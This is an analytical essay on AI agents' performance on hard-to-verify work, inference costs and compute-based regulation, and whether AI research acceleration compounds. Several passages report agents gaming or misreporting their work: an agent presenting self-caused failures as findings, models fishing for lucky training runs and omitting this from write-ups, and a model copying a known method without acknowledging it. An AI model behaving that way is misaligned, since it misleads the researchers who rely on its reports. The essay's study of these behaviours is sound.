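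How far the success extends depends on the kind of feedback available in a field. Sales forecasts, credit decisions and some medical diagnoses have clear but delayed outcomes, while a recommendation to enter a new market has no clear outcome.

### Asking experts whether the work is good enough

METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. METR still rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If both findings are right, a design can meet METR's bar without being useful.

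In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a similar test, LMCA, to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its September summary (METR, 2026). LMCA contains over a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts score each argument, and the model gets credit for giving similar scores. This measures whether a model recognises a good argument, which is easier than producing one. A developer could also train on the experts' scores, which would make the task largely checkable.

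METR's results provide little evidence of how fast agents are improving at this work. Its tests include few judgement tasks, and most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Matt Putz of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that judgement tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to people. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI could hand a task over only to a model that scored 100% on it. In November, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. That was still short of the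 employee standard, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. In November the models also ranked their own output above better work by people, which is worrying because developers want to use them as graders.

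The share of acceptable work can grow much faster than the average rubric score. Suppose acceptable work must meet ten criteria, and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each. At 65% per criterion, it would meet all ten in 1.3% of attempts. At 82%, it would do so in 14%, a tenfold increase from a rise of about a quarter in the average score. Real criteria are not independent, and Epoch AI found no acceptable work at either level, perhaps because the models keep failing the same hard criteria. Even so, the share of acceptable work can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

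Epoch AI's choice of tasks also holds its average down. It removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models do well, the average could stay at 65% for years while agents take over more of the work.

Two better-known tests gave very different impressions in the autumn of 2025, largely because their definitions of success differ. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals in 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. At launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 50%, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Counting ties makes a model look slightly better than it is. If 10% of comparisons are ties,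 a model exactly as good as the experts scores 55%.

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, and counts a project as automated only if the result is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. In its early results, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. About 46% of the failures were below a professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or in an unusable form. These agents are more than a year old, so the figures are weak evidence of what Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra can do. They do illustrate how a model can compete with experts on a well-specified document and still fail almost every complete project, which may involve video, architectural drawings or dozens of files.

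The choice of fields also affects the results. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own test has 206 tasks in areas where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. That is sensible for comparing the newest models, but GDPval's approach is more useful for finding out how much ordinary office work agents can do.

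### Closing, constant or widening?

Benjamin Todd gives the most optimistic answer in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026). He argues that people mistake weaker performance for slow improvement, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check work. In his view, checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer. If LMCA scores keep rising as they have since 2023, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

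Some of Todd's other evidence is weaker. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI text to passages by writers such as Ursula Le Guin more than half the time, but quick choices between short passages favour writing that pleases at first glance. They are little evidence of whether a model could sustain a novel. Todd himself thinks that creative writing, conceptual reasoning and the ability to choose good research questions may be improving more slowly than average.

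Naam takes the opposite view. According to Faisal's summary of Naam's figures, the gap between benchmarks and real work has roughly tripled since June. These figures have the same problems as Naam's other estimates, including the conversion from Epoch AI's index and the effect of impossible tasks. They also compare tidy tasks with messy ones inside AI companies, where much of the messy work is still code that a program can test.

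Better evidence for a widening gap comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. METR (2026) similarly limited its claim after testing Claude Mythos 5.2, calling it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

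Todd and Naam could both be right, because one measures the gap in years and the other as a ratio. If open-ended work always trails checkable work by two years, the ratio between their time horizons depends on how fast those horizons grow. Horizons that double every seven months, as METR first estimated, grow 11-fold in two years, while horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about 100-fold. The ratio would therefore widen roughly ninefold as progress sped up, even though the lag stayed the same, and it would narrow again only if open-ended work later sped up in the same way.

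The lag is the better measure for predicting when agents will be able to do a particular kind of work. To track it, researchers would need a fixed set of open-ended tasks that take people from one hour to several days, and would have to keep each task even after models mastered it. Professionals would do the same tasks. Reviewers would then judge work by old models, new models and people together, without knowing which was which, so that their standards could not drift from year to year. They would record whether a client could use the work unchanged and, if not, how long it took to fix. Scoring the same work against a rubric would show whether models were improving faster on the rubric than in the reviewers' judgments.

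In METR's tests on checkable work, models reached a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks in the spring of 2025 and on eight-hour tasks early in 2026. If open-ended work lags by a couple of years, as Todd estimates, we should expect reviewers to accept about half of agents' one-hour open-ended tasks by the spring of 2027 and half of their eight-hour ones by early 2028. If the one-hour milestone arrives on time but the eight-hour one takes two or three more years, the lag is growing, and Kapoor and colleagues' phrase "growing chasm" will be accurate.

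## What long runs cost, and what that does to rules based on training compute

Long runs are expensive mainly because the model reprocesses its history at every turn. Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, this cost recurs every time an agent runs. The difference matters to regulators because laws in Europe and California identify the most powerful models by the computing power used to train them.

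### The price of rereading

Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to its history. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 400,000 on the last. For *n* turns of *b* tokens each, the total is

$$b(1+2+\dots+n)=\frac{b\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

This comes to 40.2 million tokens, equivalent to processing the complete history 100 times. Doubling the number of turns would quadruple the total.

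If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each turn, then at illustrative prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written, reading costs $201 and writing costs $2.50.

Caching cuts the cost of reading by reusing the servers' earlier calculations. The developer might charge a tenth of the normal price for text the servers have already processed. That text still costs something because the servers have to store those calculations and consult them for every new token. Compaction cuts the amount of reading. In the table, the harness replaces the history with a 10,000-token summary after every 50 turns.

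| Arrangement | Tokens read | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40.2 million | $204 |
| Compaction only | 12 million | $63 |
| Caching only | 40.2 million | $24 |
| Both | 12 million | $11 |

Compaction also changes how the cost grows. A run of 400 turns would cost about $89 with caching alone and $23 with caching and compaction. But the two methods interfere with each other, because whenever the harness writes a summary or deletes an old tool result, the servers have to recalculate everything after the change.

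Failures and parallel attempts raise the cost. If an $11 run succeeds half the time, each success costs $22 on average, and someone also has to spend time finding out which runs succeeded.

### What agents cost compared with people

OpenAI values its own researchers' use of agents at the prices it charges customers. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using over $600 a day, and OpenAI put the 90th percentile at over $7,000. The median reached $2,400 in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). This fourfold rise in about two months matches the growth rate Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

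At $150 an hour, a wage METR uses for skilled engineers, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of human work. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or 45.6 hours, per researcher per day in October. Dividing $2,400 by 45.6 gives about $53 per agent-hour. The true average is probably higher, because $2,400 is the median and a few heavy users raise average spending well above it. The list price includes whatever profit OpenAI makes on sales, so its own costs may be lower, but chips that run internal agents cannot serve customers at the same time.

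The number of hours an agent runs does not measure what it achieves. METR (2026) compared agents and people by cost on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The starting record was 85.56 seconds. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,400. METR ran six agents on the same problem and looked for the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, which it calls the expenditure horizon.

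After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated horizons between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported improvements that disappeared on retesting. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' contributions.

Below the horizon, agents are better value than people. They quickly find the improvements they can, but a second run tends to find the same ones. People progress more slowly but keep finding new ones. Cheaper tokens would have made little difference, because experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR considers its set-up inefficient but doubts that a more efficient one would have raised the agents' best results.

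This result comes from one task and models from July or earlier, and METR did not test people working together with agents. Each new model could move the horizon. If a future agent keeps finding improvements as steadily as people do, the two cost curves may never cross, in which case a company would have no financial reason to give such work to a person.

For ordinary office tasks, the cost of tokens may matter less than the cost of checking the work. An hour of review at $150 costs more than 13 of the $11 runs in the table. Automatic checks therefore make agents cheaper to use as well as easier to train.

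### Do falling prices solve the problem?

Ord's economic argument starts from a simple difference between training and running a model. If a developer spends *F* on training, people use the model for *N* tasks, and each task costs *v* to run, then

$$\text{cost per task}=\frac{F}{N}+v$$

If a model does ten times as many tasks, the training cost per task falls to a tenth, but the cost of running each task stays the same. Suppose a developer could improve a model either by spending another $1 billion on training or by letting it reason for longer, at an extra $10 per task. Over a billion tasks, the extra training would add $1 to the cost of each, while the longer reasoning would add $10 however many tasks the model did.

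Epoch AI accepts the distinction but replies that *v* changes over time. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of the questions in the FrontierMath benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year. Epoch AI's very rough estimate of the general trend is a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an agent can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

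Distillation, which trains small models to imitate large ones, pushes the price down. So do more concise reasoning and better chips. Epoch AI warns that distilled models seem more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the price of dependable work may fall more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

Independent estimates from MIT support the same range. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates what it cost to run models on science, mathematics and software tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Estimates based on price per token can show a much faster fall because they miss the extra tokens that reasoning models use. OpenAI has reported a 40-fold annual fall in its "price per intelligence unit", according to The Decoder, but the result depends heavily on how the company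 defines the unit.

The same data also support Ord. Although reaching a fixed score became much cheaper, running the benchmarks cost the same or more, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. The evidence is weakest for long-horizon agents. Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 price points for SWE-bench Verified, their software test, and could not be sure its price had fallen at all. They did not cover newer agent benchmarks.

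More recent evidence is also mixed. About two months after its predecessor, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. Over roughly the same period, the median OpenAI researcher's spending rose from $600 to $2,400 a day. If prices fall by a factor of 5–10 each year, a fixed amount of work becomes only about 25–30% cheaper in two months, so researchers must have been buying far more work, or more difficult work.

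Bills might not fall, because the length of the tasks agents can complete, as measured by METR's time horizons, has recently grown about tenfold a year. If the tokens a task needs grow in proportion to its length, token prices would have to fall tenfold a year to keep the cost of the longest feasible task constant. If they fell fivefold, that cost would double each year. So Epoch AI is probably right about companies that give agents the same work every year, but Ord's concern applies to companies that always give the best agent the longest task it can do.

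Scarce chips and power would make the second company's bill grow faster. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the fall in prices to competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which any provider can offer, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The price still fell about threefold a year. If a shortage stopped competition and cheaper hardware from lowering prices, the cost of the longest task would more than triple each year.

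OpenAI says computing power limits research and may become a more important limit as others ease. Its chips are unlikely to sit idle. In August, new security restrictions cut the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% in a week, but extra use by other models offset about 85% of the drop.

### When users pay for the gains

Ord also thinks the shift to inference compute will change what governments can control (*Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, 2025). Developers may use most of the extra inference compute in deployment, when the model works for users, or in training, to build a better model. Both already happen, but they have nearly opposite effects.

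If the extra compute goes into deployment, the first human-level systems will arrive in small numbers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimates that the chips used to train a leading model can run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many. The first such systems might even cost more than the people they could replace. Policymakers could then see demonstrations of these systems, and safety researchers could study them, before they changed the economy.

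Stealing a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, would also become less rewarding. The thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which would be most of the cost of using the model at scale. Open-weight models would matter less too, since each user would have to supply the computing power. Ord makes an exception for someone who needs only a few excellent answers, for example about how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. That person could afford a great deal of inference on each question, so more models would become dangerous when used this way.

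Access would become less equal. OpenAI already charged ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most inference compute. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) contrasts this with Andy Warhol's remark that no amount of money can buy a better Coke. The benefits would also vary by task, because extra inference helps most with work that takes people a long time or that a program can check.

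Governments would find it harder to monitor developers by watching large data centres, because developers can spread inference over many sites, while training works best with the chips in one place. Spreading inference out eases the problem of supplying enormous amounts of electricity to one location, but it does not reduce the total needed. It also weakens export controls on chips and rules that make cloud companies identify their customers.

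Finally, a model below a legal limit on training compute could perform like one above it. Ord's February essay gives a rule of thumb for a model trained with *C* operations and run with *k* times the usual inference compute:

$$\log_{10} C_{\text{effective}}=\log_{10} C+0.7\log_{10}k$$

With $C=10^{24}$ and $k=10{,}000$, the result is 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations. The evidence is consistent with values from 0.5 to 1 in place of 0.7, which give a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. Many methods also stop helping long before a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, but they were different models, so this does not show that an older model could use the same increase.

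Falling prices would make some of these effects temporary. If prices fall by a factor of 5–10 each year, they would offset a 100-fold increase in running costs in two to three years, and the number of affordable copies would rise accordingly. Someone who stole a model's weights would benefit less, because much of the price drop comes from newer models.

### When developers spend inference in training

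A developer can instead use a model's expensive, carefully reasoned answers to train its successor. In its simplest form, this method produces better pretraining text. Ord is more concerned about a cycle in which the developer uses extra inference to improve a model's results, trains a new model to match those results without the extra inference, and then repeats the process with the new model.

AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned this way. At each stage the program searched through thousands of continuations, and its neural network learned to predict the moves the search selected. Within 72 hours it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network still rated 3,055.

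A game of Go has a clear winner, and nobody knows whether the cycle can improve language models as much as it improved Go programs. Ord lists several ways it could fail, including an early plateau or a need for ever larger models. He also wrote in 2025 that no AI company had yet made it work for language models, which is a reason to doubt that it will.

If it worked, the weights would contain the gains, and most of the effects of deployment spending would reverse. Anyone who stole the weights or downloaded an open-weight model would get a highly capable model that was cheap to run. Users with little money could get nearly the same quality as rich ones. The first human-level AI workers could number in the millions on the day training ended, with no period when they were too expensive to use.

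Ord emphasises that a company could quickly make its best model much better without anyone outside knowing, then surprise the world by releasing it. He therefore wants developers to disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

### What the legal thresholds count

The EU AI Act, as enacted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The Act's recitals count compute used for any activity intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Reinforcement learning therefore counts, along with the inference that produces its rollouts.

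California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and explicitly counts reinforcement learning toward it. Its stricter duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither threshold counts the inference compute that users use to run a finished model.

Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning can determine whether a rule covers a model. Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. If its chips had each averaged 10¹⁵ operations per second during reinforcement learning, they would have added 2.5 × 10²⁵. The real figure is probably lower, because chips usually run well below their top speed when generating text. Beam would exceed the EU threshold if its chips averaged more than about a quarter of 10¹⁵ operations per second, but it would remain far below California's threshold either way.

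DeepSeek's R1 shows how capable a model below both thresholds can be. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, puts its training at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations and notes that it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Long reasoning and efficient training both contributed, so R1 does not show how much inference alone can improve a model.

If a developer improves a model in secret, when its legal duties begin matters more than the compute count. Ord points out that the EU threshold triggers oversight only when the developer places the model on the EU market. SB 53 can apply earlier because it covers developers that have begun training a model above its threshold.

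### Repairing the thresholds

The most obvious fix is to add users' inference compute to the total. Ord objects that the law would then regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself. One user's run would also add very little to the total, even if it were dangerous. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token. A model of Beam's size would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations to process the 400,000 new tokens in the 200-turn example. Even if attention multiplied that by ten, it would take about 50 million such runs to reach 10²⁵. A harmless model would pass the threshold if enough people used it.

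Ord suggests two thresholds instead. The law would cover every model with more than 10²⁶ operations of pretraining, as well as models above perhaps 10²⁴ that have been trained to use long inference. He concedes that this is more complicated and harder to apply. Developers now routinely train models to reason at length, so the two thresholds might also amount to a single threshold of 10²⁴, which would cover many more models than lawmakers intended.

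A regulator could also judge models by what they can do. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if it is below the compute threshold. SB 53 gives California no such power. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess risk. Caparelli Piochi would go further, with three additions to that code:

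- Developers would declare the maximum amount of reasoning that a user can request in one call to the model.
- They would test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum as well as at lower settings.
- In high-risk uses, they would keep full records of the model's reasoning for auditors.

Caparelli Piochi acknowledges several limitations. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control how much inference others use, and could only publish guidance. Distillation can pass a large model's abilities to a small one that is below the threshold and needs no extra inference. Written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A cap on each call does little to limit the total inference used by an agent that makes hundreds of calls, so developers would need to declare and test a budget for the whole run.

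Training thresholds still have some use. In February 2025 Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach, but by October he wrote only that it "complicates" it. The most capable models still tend to be those trained with the most compute, and they also benefit from extra inference. A training threshold is also easy to apply before anyone has tested the model, so it can still determine which models need testing.

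The hard part is choosing how much to spend on the tests. At $11 a run, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $11,000, which a large developer could easily afford. But a government or a criminal group might spend $100,000 on a single task, and testing at that level would cost $10 million for just one attempt at each task. Testers could instead run every task at several affordable budgets and plot the scores against spending. If scores levelled off, a user with more money would probably gain little by spending more with the same methods. If scores were still rising at the largest budget, the developer could not treat the highest score as the model's limit.

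## Are agents speeding up AI research, and can the effect compound?

OpenAI pays for its researchers to use agents heavily because it expects the agents to speed up research, and they almost certainly do to some degree. It is much less clear whether the effect compounds, because agents could help build better agents for a year or two and then run into limits that more agents cannot remove.

### Three links in the loop

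In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, divides the loop into three links. In his account, better models supply more research labour, measured by the useful work done. More labour raises total research effort, which also includes the computing power for experiments. More effort produces better models, which supply still more labour.

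The first link is weak if models improve on tests without becoming more useful to researchers, or if agents write code quickly but people still choose projects and check results at the old speed. The second link fails if experiments have to wait for chips. Davidson adds that some new algorithms may emerge only in very large training runs, which a company cannot do more often just because it has more agents. The third link weakens as the easy improvements run out.

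Davidson asks whether the loop would accelerate even with a fixed amount of computing power. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that each doubling of a model's efficiency multiplies research labour by $2^a$, that each doubling of labour multiplies research effort by $2^b$, and that each doubling of efficiency takes $2^d$ times as much effort as the one before. Then

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}}=2^{\,d-ab}$$

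With *a* = 2, *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *b* were 0.6, each would take 13% less time than the one before. If the first took four months, even an unlimited number of doublings would fit within 31 months, so something outside the model would have to stop the process before then. If *b* were 0.4, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and after ten of them the interval would have quadrupled. These numbers are invented, but current estimates of *b* are far too rough to tell 0.4 from 0.6.

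A loop that slows down in this way can still have a large effect. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even if progress never accelerates after that.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to examine its internal data. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and tokens (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and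 the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

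Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

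METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this guess, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, so the public has little evidence about Davidson's second link.

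Anthropic had published a lower estimate in August, when it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

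### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

Cotra used the study's result to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material. Her calculation has three steps.

First, a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If chips keep arriving at the old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. When overall progress is *x* times as fast and algorithms used to supply a share *s* of it,

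$$\text{speed-up in algorithms}=1+\frac{x-1}{s}$$

For a doubled pace, this gives 2.5 if algorithms previously supplied two thirds of the growth and 3 if they supplied half. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 but widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not be the only cause.

Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, and gives labour *L* and experiment compute *K* equal weight:

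$$\text{pace of algorithmic progress}\propto L^{w}K^{1-w},\qquad w=0.5$$

If *K* stays on its old path, the labour multiplier is the algorithmic speed-up raised to the power 1/*w*, which here means squaring the speed-up. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner when researchers work through the easy ones faster. Cotra judges that after several months at the new pace, the multiplier may have to be about 10, meaning that each researcher would have to think, read, type and do everything else ten times as fast. Having ten times as many researchers would not be equivalent, because a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person.

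This requirement grows quickly. Suppose that before agents mattered, research effort had to double each year to keep algorithms improving at a steady pace. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{2.5}$, or 5.7, each year to sustain that pace. Hiring and new chips still double effort, so agents have to supply the remaining factor of 2.8. Because effort grows only with the square root of labour, agents must multiply labour by 8 each year. A labour multiplier that starts at 6.25 has to reach about 10 after three months and 50 after a year to keep the pace from falling.

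One small experiment suggests how fast agents are adding labour. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 to help them make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match the others' results after eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart, and three such steps a year would multiply labour by 5.8. That is somewhat short of eightfold, but the estimate comes from a pilot with one well-defined task, so it is compatible with either an accelerating or a slowing loop.

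### If experiments need more computing power

Cotra assumes equal weights. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives labour slightly more weight, 0.55, and the true value could also be lower. The table shows how many times more labour each weight requires, before the third step.

| Labour's weight | Algorithms improve 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
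| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 16 |
| 0.33 | 8 | 16 | 27 |

If experiments need more computing power than Cotra assumes, today's acceleration implies an even larger labour multiplier. If labour has a weight of one third, researchers would have to be working up to 27 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Either labour has a greater weight, or AI labour explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Davidson takes the first view and argues that the doubled pace rules out the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks, though he thinks a bottleneck could appear later.

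A low weight on labour would also make compounding harder. To double the pace of algorithmic progress again, agents would need to supply four times as much labour if the weight is 0.5, and eight times as much if it is one third. The formula may also overstate the effect of extra labour, because it assumes labour can make up for scarce chips without limit. Once a company has run every informative small experiment, extra labour might achieve almost nothing until the company gets more chips.

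Squaring also magnifies METR's uncertainty. With Cotra's equal weights, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires 2.1 to 2.6 times the labour, while a speed-up of 3 requires 16 to 25 times.

Kwa (2026), another METR researcher giving a personal view, reached a lower figure using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI sped up nothing else, the same kind of formula puts the labour multiplier at $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8. For the multiplier to reach 10, everything apart from coding would have to speed up by a factor of 12.5. Code output has probably risen since the spring, which would reduce that requirement. But AI code may be wordier, and AI may help less with high-stakes code. Adjusting for both lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1.

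Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about 12, close to her own estimate. But developers in an earlier METR study thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do now. In May, METR (2026) judged that a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. A severalfold labour multiplier seems likely, but the case for 10 depends heavily on the weights in Cotra's formula.

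### What OpenAI's researchers do with agents

OpenAI publishes more about research activity than about the resulting speed-up. Before June 2026, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and the ratio kept rising in the autumn. Running time includes failed attempts and waiting, so it is weak evidence of how much faster research went.

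In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly, so agents may explain only part of the increase. Researchers also asked one another for technical help less often. One team stopped holding office hours, and an internal support channel received fewer questions.

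Such counts can rise without producing better models. In November OpenAI also listed its own capability index, OpenAI ECI, among its research outputs. Such an index is more relevant to the third link, although it leaves out skills that its tests do not cover.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output tokens by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and grew over the following months, as did technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share. Planning takes few words, so that small share could still include important decisions, but OpenAI says people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

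A tenfold labour multiplier is hard to reach if some of a researcher's work can't be skipped and has to proceed at human speed. If that share is a tenth, the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast, even if agents do the rest instantly. If it is a fifth, the limit is five times. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

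Anthropic describes its researchers' role differently. According to The Decoder, the company said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. The two companies may be counting different things. An agent makes hundreds of small choices about what to try next within a project that a person chose, and those could easily outnumber the decisions about which projects to start.

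### Agents working alone

Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent method from human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access, and neither had seen SDPO (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time, the legitimate part of the method achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

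Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them. The write-ups also overstated how new and useful the methods were. A researcher would therefore have to check everything, which would use up some of the time the agent saves.

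Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so Epoch AI could test only whether they could make the method work, not whether they would invent it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a partial copy of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so implementing a known idea was also difficult.

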